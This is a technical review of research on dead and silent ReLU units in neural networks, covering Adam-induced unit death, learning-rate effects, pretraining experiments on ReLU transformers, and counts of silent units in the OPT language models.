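Dufort-Labbé and colleagues discuss this in an appendix titled "Adam is a Neuron Killer". They suggest that units with very small gradients are at risk because $\epsilon$ then dominates the denominator. This can't be the cause, because $\epsilon$ is added to the denominator and can only make the steps smaller. Their other explanation does fit the calculation: $v$ adapts more slowly than $m$, so a few sudden gradients can cause very large steps. However, they give $\beta_2$ as 0.99 rather than 0.999, and at that value the effect is much weaker:

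| $\beta_2$, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | First step after a spike | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.2 learning rates | 32 learning rates |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 6.2 |

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had already given the same explanation and tested a remedy in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorize random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then continued training with new random labels. Gradients are small once a network has memorized its data, and they jump when the labels change. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, training diverged and most of the ReLU units died. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 and adding a constant of 0.001 to $v$ under the square root prevented this. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes because they were made together,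 but both reduce the step after a spike in the gradient.

Momentum can also kill units without Adam. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* analyzes a model with a single ReLU and shows how momentum carries its parameters into the dead region. In the paper's experiments, ReLUs died more easily when the target values varied very little.

Dead units can accumulate over long sequences of tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks at a step size of 0.01, measured on 2,000 random images at the start of each task. The paper treats this as one cause of the network's declining ability to learn. However, the 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues found that across 128 reinforcement-learning agents, having more dead units correlated with better learning on some problems and worse learning on others.

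### Rare firing and noisy labels

Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analyze a single ReLU unit that learns to match a target from normally distributed inputs. Near the solution, the error in all but three directions of its weights shrinks on each step by the factor

$$1 - \eta \Pr[y > 0]$$

where $\Pr[y > 0]$ is the probability that the unit fires. With a learning rate of 0.01, a unit that fires on half its inputs halves these errors in about 140 steps. One that fires on 5% of them needs about 1,400 steps.

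Douglas and Yu conclude that "dying" ReLUs are mainly slow learners. But their analysis can't produce a dead unit because, to make the mathematics tractable, they let a unit learn whenever its target is positive, even if the unit itself is off. The result is useful for units that fire rarely, but doesn't explain why some stop completely. They also measured how often units fired in four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The average was generally below 50% in layers without skip connections, and in three of the four networks it tended to fall with depth. These layer averages measure sparsity and don't show how many units were dead.

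By contrast, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that the learning rate alone can determine whether a hidden layer dies. Their network has $2k$ hidden units without biases. The output weights are fixed, half at $+1$ and half at $-1$. Only the input weights, which start between $-1$ and $1$, are trained. Each input has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a unit's pre-activation is one of its weights. The label is set by a new coin flip at every step, so there is nothing to learn, and the network updates only when its answer is wrong.

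As $k$ grows, the following holds with high probability:

- If the learning rate is at least 1, every hidden unit ends up silent on every input.
- If it is at most $1/k$, about half of the units or more remain active on each input, and the network's output shrinks to nearly zero.

When the steps are large, three wrong answers can deactivate both the positive and the negative units. Suppose the output for some input is positive and the label is negative. The update lowers the weights of the active positive units by the learning rate. These weights were at most 1, so all of those units become inactive. The same update raises the weights of the active negative units, and the output becomes negative. The second wrong answer returns the negative units' weights to their starting values, and the third makes those units inactive too.

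With small steps, the positive and negative units balance each other before many of them cross zero. With 2,000 hidden units, the weights typically need to move only about 0.015 to bring the output close to zero. After that, the updates mostly cancel out.

The theorem concerns an artificial case, and its threshold of 1 doesn't carry over to real data. When Cornacchia and colleagues trained on MNIST with random labels, all the hidden units died at a learning rate of only 0.001. An image has many bright pixels, so one step changes many of the weights that contribute to the same pre-activation. In a setting with biases and normally distributed inputs, the units died because their biases drifted steadily downward.

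Large learning rates can also favor rarely active units by limiting which solutions training can reach. Gradient descent with large steps can settle only where the loss surface is fairly flat, and a unit that fires on few examples adds little curvature. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) found that raising the learning rate left more units active on only a small part of the data. The weights of the remaining units grew to compensate. A high count of silent units after training with a large learning rate could therefore partly reflect a flat solution, rather than units that died by accident.

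### From image classifiers to language models

The basic mechanism should carry over to a transformer's ReLU units, since their gradients follow the same equations. The vectors entering an MLP layer have entries of both signs, but they can share a common direction. In a model with 768-entry vectors normalized to length $\sqrt{768}$, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a dot product of 384, so a gradient step on one also moves the unit's pre-activation on the other a long way in the same direction.

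The death and revival rates are much less likely to carry over to transformers. ResNet-18 has batch normalization between the weights and the ReLU, and its learned scale and shift can make a filter inactive. A transformer's MLP layer usually has no normalization at that point, so it also lacks one possible way to revive dead units. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that layer normalization, when applied to the pre-activations, links the units in a layer and gives even negative pre-activations a gradient. Adam-like optimizers can turn that gradient into substantial updates, which may revive a dead unit. In a standard transformer, the normalization comes before the input weights, so it can't do this.

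The training data also differ. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same 50,000 images for 250 passes and could fit them almost perfectly, after which the gradients faded and units stopped dying. A language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times and never reaches zero loss, so the noise continues for as long as the learning rate stays high. Its text also contains many rare words and patterns. A unit that responds to one of them may get no gradient for thousands of steps and then a sudden spike, which is when Adam takes its largest steps.

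Outdated averages may make transformer training unstable. *Adafactor* (2018) found that translation models trained with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ became unstable without warmup (a gradual increase in the learning rate), and that their updates were larger than intended. The paper didn't establish whether the large updates caused the instability or resulted from it, and it didn't count dead units.

Many large language models are trained with warmup, which keeps the earliest steps small, and with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which cuts the total movement after a spike from 32 times the learning rate to about 6 times. The calculation doesn't apply to newer optimizers such as Muon, which updates whole weight matrices together. Accidental death therefore remains a plausible cause of silent units in language models, but the small-network experiments can't show how common it is.

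## Pretraining runs that track unused units in ReLU transformers

Wild and Anderson provide the most detailed record of units becoming inactive in a language model. They followed their models from the first training batch to the last, while Voita and colleagues counted inactive units in models that were already trained.

Their main model is a six-layer transformer with 32,768 ReLU units in each MLP layer. They trained it with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) for a million steps to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web text. They count a unit as in use if it fires on at least one of the 8,192 tokens in a batch.

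| Layer | In use, first batch | Switched on | Switched off | In use at the end | Silent in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% | 0.3% |

During training, the share of units in use fell from nearly all to 13% in layer 0, the first layer, and rose from 87.5% to 95.6% in the last layer. At the end, about 30% of the network's units were silent, and almost half of them were in layer 0.

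The last column, found by subtracting the others, gives the units that were silent in both the first batch and the final count. Wild and Anderson put this group at about 5% of a layer, while the average in the table is 4%. They suggest that a better initialization might bring these units into use, but they didn't test one. About six in seven of the units silent in the final count had fired in the first batch, so their weights had received at least some training and can't be pure initialization noise.

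Most units in layer 0 stayed active until about step 8,000. The number of active units then fell quickly, while those that remained active fired more often. At the end of training, among the units active in a 512-token sequence, the median unit fired on about 69 tokens in layer 0 and on three to nine tokens in the other layers. The number of active units also fell in layers 1 and 2 but partly recovered, so some silent units there must have started firing. The counts had settled in every layer by about step 70,000.

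A later layer can also use only a very small share of its units, as layer 6 did in a 14-layer version with half as many units per layer.

### Whether the deaths were accidental

The small-network experiments suggest that units can die by accident, through one large step or accumulated noise. Wild and Anderson doubt that this explains the silent units in their model, partly because some of them became active again, but mainly because of when the units died. They reason that random deaths would occur at a similar rate throughout training, or would at least follow the learning rate. Instead, very few units died in the first 8,000 steps, which they describe as covering the period of highest learning rate, and a great many died soon afterwards.

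They conclude that units stop activating because of the kind of features each layer learns. They hypothesize that layer 0 represents a token by the graded values of a small set of units that fire often, while later layers come closer to an on/off code, in which each token switches on a few units out of a very large set. Layer 0 would therefore need fewer units than later layers.

The learning-rate schedule weakens the argument from timing. The rate rose to a peak of 0.003 over the first 5,000 steps and then followed a cosine decay, which starts slowly. More than half of the quiet period was therefore warmup. If the decay lasted for the full million steps, the rate at step 50,000 was still 99.5% of the peak, so the wave of deaths also happened near the highest learning rate.

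Accumulated noise would also produce a delay. In the random-walk model from the previous section, deaths are rare at first and then become common. If 2.5% of the units have died by step 8,000, then under this model 45% would be dead by step 50,000, when the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far is 8.6 times as large.

The differences between layers are harder to explain as accidents. All six layers had the same width, initialization scheme and optimizer, yet layer 0 lost 84% of its units and layer 5 lost 4%. Accidents could still cause this difference if layer 0 had noisier gradients, or inputs that all lay far from zero in the same direction, but Wild and Anderson report neither quantity.

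They also trained the model at other peak learning rates, which allows a more direct test. These are the shares of units in use at the end:

| Layer | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4% | 24.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 93.4% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 55.8% | 63.5% | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
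| All | 77.2% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

In layers 1, 4 and 5, every increase in the learning rate left fewer units in use, as the accidental account predicts. Layer 0 follows the same pattern up to 0.003 and then partly reverses, but the reversal may be chance. Another run with the same settings at the standard rate of 0.003 ended with 22.7% of layer 0's units in use instead of 13.3%, a larger difference than the one between the runs at 0.003 and 0.005. For layer 0, only the 37% in use at the lowest rate stands out clearly.

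Layer 2 is the main problem for the accidental account, because the share of its units in use rises steadily with the learning rate, from 56% to 76%. The table shows that higher learning rates silence more units in most layers, contrary to what the timing argument implies, but they can't be the only cause.

Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, found unit deaths that look much more like accidents. They trained very small ReLU transformers on five-letter strings from a five-letter alphabet and could test all 3,125 possible strings. In their largest model, with eight layers of 256 units, nearly 10% of the units never fired on any string. Those units are unreachable in this toy setting. Sampling text could not establish that a unit is unreachable in a full-sized language model.

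The share of dead units rose in sudden jumps that closely coincided with loss spikes, in which the loss shoots up and then returns to its earlier level. This happened with Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the setting at which a gradient spike after a quiet spell causes the largest movement. With $\beta_1$ reduced from 0.9 to 0.01, the spikes were more severe and the share of dead units fluctuated more. The calculation from the previous section gives a possible reason. The first step after a spike is about 31 learning rates long with $\beta_1 = 0.01$, compared with 3.2 at the usual setting. The lower learning rate used in that run offsets only a small part of the difference.

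Ren and Liu saw neither spikes nor a rise in dead units with SGD and momentum, but they used a learning rate of 0.001 for both SGD and Adam, which weakens the comparison. Adam rescales small gradients and SGD doesn't, so the SGD network's weights may simply have changed much less. It's unclear whether the spikes killed the units or the dying units caused the spikes. Spikes occurred even in versions of the model without MLP layers, so dying units can't be their only cause.

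The training data in this experiment contained just 80 different strings, repeated many times. C4 is far more varied, and Wild and Anderson don't report whether the neuron deaths they observed coincided with loss spikes. Each account could therefore be correct for the models it describes.

### Removing silent units partway through training

Wild and Anderson tested whether the silent units were still useful to the network. At step 50,000 they recorded which units were silent on one batch, about 30% of the total, and forced those units to output zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. (They describe this as the last 90% of training, though it is 95%.) The masked network reached the same accuracy as an unmasked one, with no statistical difference over the course of training.

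As a check, they masked the same share of units chosen at random, and performance collapsed. The network therefore could not have done without just any 30% of its units. The check adds little about the silent units, because a random mask mostly removes active ones.

The mask kept silent units from becoming active again, so revivals after step 50,000 can't have contributed much to accuracy. Permanently removing dead filters from ResNet-18 had a similarly small effect. The mask also disabled rarely firing units that were silent on the chosen batch. Either there were few of these units or disabling them had too little effect to change average accuracy. For example, a unit that responds to one rare name could be disabled without visibly changing that average.

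The test covers only continued training on the same kind of text. Wild and Anderson didn't fine-tune the masked network on something new, where spare capacity would be most likely to show.

### Training a narrower network from the start

If the silent units were surplus, it should also be possible to leave them out from the start. To test this, Wild and Anderson trained the standard network and counted how many units each layer used at the end. They then trained a new network from scratch with exactly that many units in each layer. If the count measured what a layer needs, nearly every unit in the second network should have been in use.

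Instead, the narrower layers again left a similar share of their units unused:

| Layer | Width, round 1 | In use, round 1 | Width, round 2 | In use, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 22.7% | 7,455 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 32,768 | 75.7% | 24,807 | 74.6% |
| 2 | 32,768 | 69.4% | 22,743 | 70.6% |
| 3 | 32,768 | 74.7% | 24,478 | 79.4% |
| 4 | 32,768 | 85.2% | 27,926 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 98.2% | 32,200 | 98.5% |

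Layer 0, for example, used 7,455 units in the first round. In the second round, it started with only 7,455 and used 1,364 of them. The second network also performed substantially worse than the first.

The mask removes about 30% of units and the narrower layers remove about 29%, but only the narrower layers hurt performance. The silent units were therefore surplus by step 50,000, when the mask was applied, but not at the start of training.

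The results can be reconciled if the units were useful before they stopped activating. Nearly all of layer 0's units were active during the first several thousand steps, and they may have helped the rest of the network learn. Another possible explanation is that a wider layer starts with more sets of random weights. If only some of these develop into useful units, a layer with 32,768 units will end up with more useful ones than a layer with 7,455, even though most of the wide layer's units stop activating. The narrower network ended with 20% fewer units in use overall, which could by itself explain its worse performance.

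Wild and Anderson favor something like the second explanation. They hypothesize that each layer can use a certain fraction of its random starting weights, whatever its width. Their other runs only partly fit this, because wider layers used a smaller fraction when they compared layers of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 units. A useful further test would be to train a new network containing only the surviving units, reset to their original starting weights. If it matched the full network, the other units would have mattered only as extra random draws of starting weights. If it did worse, the other units had probably helped early in training.

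The second round also undermines the idea that the number of units in use measures the capacity a layer needs. In reinforcement learning, Scott Norton had similarly used the number of live units in game-playing networks to measure how complex each game was, but withdraws that conclusion in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. In Pong, subtracting the average screen from every input raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64, without changing the game's complexity.

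### A penalty that switches units off

Cetin and colleagues, at the companies Sakana AI and NVIDIA, wanted silent units, because a computer can skip the calculations for a unit that outputs zero. They trained language models with ReLU gates and added a penalty on activations, known as an L1 penalty, to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + c \cdot \frac{1}{LMN} \sum_{l,m,n} |h_{l,m,n}|$$

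Here $h_{l,m,n}$ is the output of unit $n$ in layer $l$ on token $m$, and the sum runs over all $L$ layers, $M$ tokens and $N$ units per layer. The coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Such a penalty can kill units by pushing their gates closed. A gated unit outputs $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\,u$, where $z$ is the gate's pre-activation and $u$ is the second weighted sum. While the gate is open, the slope of $|h|$ with respect to $z$ is $|u|$, which is never negative, so the penalty always pushes $z$ down. The unit stays on only if the cross-entropy loss pushes $z$ up strongly enough to counter this. If the gate closes on every token, the unit is dead. These deaths are a systematic effect of the training objective, although a unit that hasn't yet learned anything useful is probably more likely to die.

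The main model has 1.5 billion parameters, with 28 layers of 5,632 units each, and was trained on about 30 billion tokens of web text. Cetin and colleagues call a unit dead at a given training step if it does not activate on any token in the batch, which contains about a million tokens. That is 128 times as many tokens as Wild and Anderson used, so units that fire rarely are less likely to be counted as dead. With the recommended penalty coefficient of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, over 30% of the units were dead on average across layers, and stronger penalties increased that share.

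The counts settled after about 1,000 steps, whereas Wild and Anderson saw few units die before step 8,000. Dewulf and colleagues also saw units die early and stay dead in squared-ReLU networks trained with Muon.

The MLP units in these L1 models have no bias, so if an input vector makes a gate's pre-activation negative, the opposite vector makes it positive. Normalization therefore can't make a unit unreachable by limiting the length of its input, as it could for the example unit with a bias of $-5$. A unit here is dead if all the input vectors that occur in training lie on the negative side of a boundary through the origin. Cetin and colleagues didn't look for text that would produce a vector on the positive side, so some of these units could be dormant.

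The number of units active on each token can keep changing long after the number of dead units has settled. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. As the models saw more data, the share of units active per token kept falling toward a limit in ReLU models but rose in models using the smooth SiLU function. They also count units as inactive on a token if they contribute very little, skipping the weakest contributions until perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has risen by 1%. In their 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, this reduced the active share by 61% compared with counting only exact zeros as inactive. The active share can fall because live units become more selective, even if no more units die.

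### What the dead units cost

With the recommended penalty, the average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks was almost unchanged, but cross-entropy rose from 2.255 to 2.297. This increase, which Cetin and colleagues call negligible, is nearly three times the difference they found between ReLU and SiLU without a penalty (2.255 and 2.240).

The increase could come from the dead units or from the penalty's effect on live ones. An appendix reports two attempts to keep units from dying, which help distinguish between these explanations.

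In the first, they partly reset dead units after every training step. For each unit whose gate had been negative throughout, they replaced the gate's input weights $w$ with

$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise with the same spread as the initial weights. If a unit stays dead for ten steps in a row, only about 35% of its old weight vector remains. The reset therefore overwrites whatever the unit had learned and gives it new chances to fire.

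In the second, they trained the network for 5,000 steps without the penalty, then raised its coefficient over another 5,000 steps to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 15 times the recommended value.

| Training method | Units active per token | Benchmark average | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| Recommended penalty | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| Recommended penalty, with resets | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
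| Delayed, stronger penalty | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

Both methods almost eliminated dead units. The network with resets had far more live units than the one with the plain penalty, but practically the same cross-entropy. Its benchmark average was 0.4 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. So dead units don't seem to be why the penalty raised the loss.

The resets don't prove that the extra units were useless under all conditions. Random noise may make a unit fire without giving it a useful function, and the penalty then pushes its activity back down. Total activity also stayed at 29 units per token, so the revived units may only have replaced others. The result agrees with the masking test because in both experiments the network did equally well on its training task with or without the units that would have been silent.

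The early steps strongly affect whether units survive. When units had 5,000 steps to learn before the penalty began, most survived, even though the penalty was 15 times as strong as one that killed over 30% of units when applied from the start. But the network became less sparse as training went on, ending with 108 active units per token, which defeats much of the penalty's purpose. Still stronger penalties had made training unstable in earlier attempts.

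Lomeli and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters using a random mixture of activation functions. When a gate's pre-activation was negative, the network used SiLU with 30% probability and ReLU otherwise, so some gradient could pass through units that ReLU would have blocked. They switched to ReLU alone for the last 5% of training. The finished model, tested with ReLU, had a loss of 1.992, compared with 2.043 for a model trained with ReLU throughout and 1.974 for one trained and tested with SiLU. Letting gradients through closed most of the gap between ReLU and SiLU, which seems at first to contradict the idea that dead units do little harm.

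However, ReLU also blocks gradients in units that are alive. A unit that fires on one token in 200 gets no gradient on the other 199, even if a small change would make it useful on some of them. The mixture supplies gradients on those tokens, while Cetin and colleagues' resets act only on units that have stopped firing altogether. The two results are compatible if most of ReLU's disadvantage comes from live units that get gradients on too few tokens. The models and training methods differ too much to confirm this, and Lomeli and colleagues don't report how many units their mixture kept alive.

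## Counts of silent units in the OPT language models

The broadest count of silent units in finished models covers OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. All OPT models use ReLU, so a unit's output is either exactly zero or positive. Meta trained them all on about the same amount of text, 180 billion tokens, which makes it easier to compare sizes. Voita and colleagues examined models ranging from 125 million parameters, with 12 MLP layers of 3,072 units each, to 66 billion parameters, with 64 layers of 36,864 units each.

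### What Voita and colleagues found

The researchers ran text through each OPT model and recorded only whether each unit's output was zero. The largest models don't fit in the memory of one graphics processor, so they loaded one layer at a time. They called a unit dead if its output was zero for all of the more than 20 million tokens tested.

The text included Wikipedia, math problems, computer code, Reddit and Hacker News comments, European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical paper abstracts and Stack Exchange questions. Much of it came from held-out parts of the datasets that OPT trained on, so unfamiliar kinds of text alone don't explain the silent units.

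Silent units were common in the first half of the network and practically absent from the second. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the units were silent, or over 25,800 per layer. Larger models had more silent units, and the live units in larger models fired less often. The layers with the most silent units were also the ones whose live units fired least often. Some of the silent units in those layers may therefore fire so rarely that only a larger sample would show them to be live.

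Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, give exact figures for three layers of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and they wanted to know whether it silences units. Their text came from five datasets, including yes/no questions, online comments and film reviews. These are the shares of units that never fired:

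| Layer | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.35% | 23.45% | 23.43% |
| Middle | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.35% |
| Last | 0.14% | 0.15% | 0.12% |

With 16-bit weights, about 3,800 of the 16,384 units in the first layer (23%) were silent, compared with about 40 in the middle layer. This difference between layers agrees with the larger survey. The 23% may be somewhat too high, since the datasets contained little of the code and mathematics that Voita and colleagues used.

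Rounding the weights to 4 bits slightly changes which inputs make a unit fire, but the number of silent units in the first layer hardly changed. This suggests that most of them aren't close to firing, though the count would also hold steady if about as many units started firing as stopped.

### Few patterns and many units

Voita and colleagues explain the silent units by comparing the number of patterns a layer has to represent with its number of units. Early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as particular words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a wide layer can have a separate unit for many of them and still have units left over. Later layers represent finer differences in meaning, which far outnumber the units, so each unit has to help represent many of them.

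On this account, the silent units are spare capacity. The account explains why they are in the first half of the network and why wider models have more of them. It also explains why the live units in the same layers fire rarely, since a unit reserved for one word fires only when that word appears.

The best support comes from units that seem to be reserved in this way. Voita and colleagues call a unit a token detector if it fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of each of one to five tokens, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. One such unit in the 66-billion-parameter model fires on "school", "schools", "schooling" and their capitalized forms. That model has 5,351 token detectors, and smaller models have fewer.

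Over 80% of these units have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect, so when one fires, it removes information about the current word from the residual stream. It also promotes words that might come next. For example, the "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions".

But token detectors are a small minority. The first 32 layers of the 66-billion-parameter model have about 1.2 million units, so even if all the detectors were in those layers, they would make up less than half a percent of the units there. A looser measure includes more units. In the largest models, a substantial share of the live units in the first half of the layers each fire almost only on one to five tokens, though they may miss many occurrences of those tokens. Some units also detect sequences of three tokens, and the number of sequences they cover rises sharply at 30 billion parameters.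 The models clearly have units dedicated to specific patterns, but this doesn't establish whether they run out of patterns for their units to detect.

In the 66-billion-parameter model, the token detectors in any single layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but across all layers they cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers missed. If a layer has more than 25,000 silent units while thousands of tokens still lack a detector, those units probably aren't silent because of a shortage of patterns to detect. Voita and colleagues describe this arrangement as a division of labour between layers. It may well be efficient, but it doesn't explain why the silent units didn't become detectors too.

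The paper argues that if the silent units respond to very rare patterns, its account would be strengthened, because even more units would be reserved for particular patterns. That would support the idea of reserved units, but it is in tension with the idea that early layers have units to spare. If 25,000 units in one layer each responded to a different rare pattern, early layers would have a great many patterns to represent, and few of the units would be spare.

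A rough comparison between models fits the idea of a limited stock of patterns. The first layer of the 6.7-billion-parameter model has about 12,600 live units, while the sparsest layers of the 66-billion-parameter model have about 11,000 at most, although they are more than twice as wide. This is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different texts and may not describe corresponding layers. Live-unit counts for every layer and model size would be a much better test.

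### Explanations from training

Units can also fall silent because of how a layer trains, regardless of the number of patterns. If a layer's inputs lie much further from the origin than from one another, all of them fall on the inactive side of many units. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, moving the inputs further from the origin before training left fewer units alive.

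They also made the task harder for image classifiers. If units fall silent because there is nothing left for them to represent, a harder task should keep more of them alive. The number of live units changed, but not in a consistent direction. This is only modest evidence against the spare-units account, because these networks were far smaller than OPT and a harder image task may not require more patterns in the layer that was tested.

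Training could explain why the 66-billion-parameter OPT model has more silent units than the 125-million-parameter one, even though the larger model's published peak learning rate is lower (0.00008 instead of 0.0006). Each unit in the larger model has 9,216 inputs instead of 768, so a step of a given size in every weight can shift the pre-activation much further. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* links the number of surviving units to the product of learning rate and number of inputs. That product is about 60% higher in the larger model.

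This product can't explain the pattern across depth, because it is the same in every layer of a model. Early layers would need some further disadvantage, such as inputs that share a stronger common direction. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether units fired, so their data can't show whether inputs to early layers share a stronger direction than inputs to later ones.

The models were all trained on about 180 billion tokens, which is roughly 1,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than three for the largest. The growth in silent units with model size may therefore be partly due to the larger models receiving less training for their size.

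Spare units and training effects may also combine to produce silent units. Wild and Anderson argue that early in training the model effectively drops the units it isn't using, and further training won't bring them back. A shortage of patterns at that stage could determine which units become inactive, and the missing gradient could then keep them inactive even if the layer later needed them. This would explain how thousands of tokens can lack a detector in a layer full of silent units. It would also fit Wild and Anderson's narrower network, where most first-layer units were again unused.

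Counts of silent units in finished models can't distinguish units that never learned anything from units that lost their function halfway through training, because both are silent at the end.

### The model without silent units

The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead units. Its units also respond to many different tokens, without the narrow selectivity seen in the other models. It is the second-smallest model in the series, but its size can't be the reason, because the next smaller and next larger models both follow the general pattern.

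Voita and colleagues point to a difference in how the 350-million-parameter model applies normalization. In the other OPT models, normalization rescales only the copy of the residual stream that enters a layer. In the 350-million-parameter model, it comes after the layer has added its output, so it rescales the stream itself. The MLP layers receive normalized vectors in both designs, but the placement of normalization affects how strongly earlier information persists in the stream and how large the gradients are when they reach the early layers.

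The 350-million-parameter model shows that a ReLU language model can train on OPT's text without ending up with silent units. This is a problem for the simplest version of the spare-units account, in which the number of patterns in the text and the number of units in a layer determine whether units fall silent. The model saw the same words and short phrases as the others, and its layers are wider than those of the 125-million-parameter model, so it should have had silent units too. The account could still hold if this model represents words by combinations of units, as its lack of selectivity suggests, but then the design of the network also affects how many units are spare.

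The exception can't show that the position of the normalization is the cause, because it is a single model from one training run and it differs from the others in other ways too. Its token embeddings have 512 dimensions, which a linear map expands to 1,024 before the first layer, and this changes the inputs to the layers where the other models have silent units. The product of its learning rate and number of inputs is also the lowest in the series, about a third below that of the 125-million-parameter model, so an explanation based on step size would also predict fewer dead units in this model.

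Normalizing before each layer is not enough to produce dead units, since T5-Base does this, like most OPT models, and Li and colleagues found no dead units in its first layer. Training two copies of a small OPT model that differ only in where they normalize would test the effect of normalization directly. This should be feasible, since Voita and colleagues trained several 125-million-parameter models for an experiment on how units represent a token's position in the text.

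### Units that one passage leaves unused

Other researchers have measured how OPT uses its units over shorter stretches of text, usually to save computation. Their figures are easy to confuse with counts of dead units.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, found that about half the units in the 6.7-billion-parameter model never fired over the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia passage. Most of these units can't be dead, since only 0.24% of the units in the middle layer and 0.14% in the last layer stayed silent across Singh and Sajjad's datasets.

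The figure is still much higher than chance would produce. On an average token, 97% of the model's units are at zero. If every unit fired independently and equally often, the share still unused after $t$ tokens would be

$$0.97^t$$

which is about 1% after 150 tokens. Half the units remain unused because the model keeps returning to the same ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this reuse directly. After the model had processed 128 tokens, they alternated between blocks of 16 tokens in which it could use any unit and blocks in which it could use only those already loaded. This restriction made its predictions only slightly worse, but they became notably worse when the permitted units were chosen at random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) also found in *ReLU² Wins* that models with ReLU or squared ReLU tend to use similar units for consecutive tokens.

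Some units also fire often in almost any text. According to *PowerInfer* (2023), 17% of the units in the 30-billion-parameter OPT model produce about 80% of all activations, so each fires about 20 times as often, on average, as one of the remaining units. Mostly the same units fired often across different tasks. Activity was very low in the first 24 of the model's 48 layers, the same half in which Voita and colleagues found silent units.

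*PowerInfer* calls the remaining 83% of the units "cold" and describes their activity as dependent on the input. These units range from ones that are silent on every input to ones that fire whenever a particular topic comes up, and a count of total activations can't separate them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that more than 90% of the units in every layer of OPT output zero on a typical token. This includes the later layers, where almost every unit fires on some input.

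### How far the pattern extends beyond OPT

OPT is an old model family. Most of its successors use smooth activation functions or gated units, and developers train them on far more text. The pattern could therefore be specific to one training recipe, and researchers have checked only parts of it in other models.

The best-supported finding is that silent units are concentrated in the early layers. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer ReLU model, 87% of first-layer units ended up silent, compared with only 4% in the last layer. Dewulf and colleagues found a similar pattern in two recent models with gated units, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2. In Rnj-1, a large share of early-layer units were dead, but the share stayed below 0.1% after layer ten. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 units in the first layer were dead.

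Their definition differs from the one used for OPT, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A unit counts as dead on a dataset if its typical activation is less than 5% of the layer's median and it contributes almost nothing to the accumulated gradients for both sets of its input weights. Such a unit can still produce a small output. More than 99% of the units that were dead on one dataset were also dead on the others, which for Rnj-1 included code, mathematics and ordinary language. It is therefore unlikely that most of these units were specialists in a subject that one dataset lacked.

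T5-Base shows that the pattern isn't universal even among ReLU models.

Models with squared ReLU would be the closest modern comparison, since they also produce exact zeros, but the available figures mostly measure sparsity rather than dead units. *BitSparse* reports that the share of zeros in Modded-NanoGPT, a small squared-ReLU model, rose from about 50% to 82% during training. That share could rise without any units dying.

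The growth with scale has less support outside OPT. Wild and Anderson found that wider layers used a smaller fraction of their units, but in small models and over a much narrower range of sizes. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) report a related trend in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which covers language models with up to 30 billion parameters, including OPT. They ran the same 10 million tokens through pairs of models from different families and looked for matching units, whose activations rose and fell more closely with each other's than with any other unit's. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units therefore has three to five times as many matches, and the share of units with a match falls to between a third and a half of what it was.

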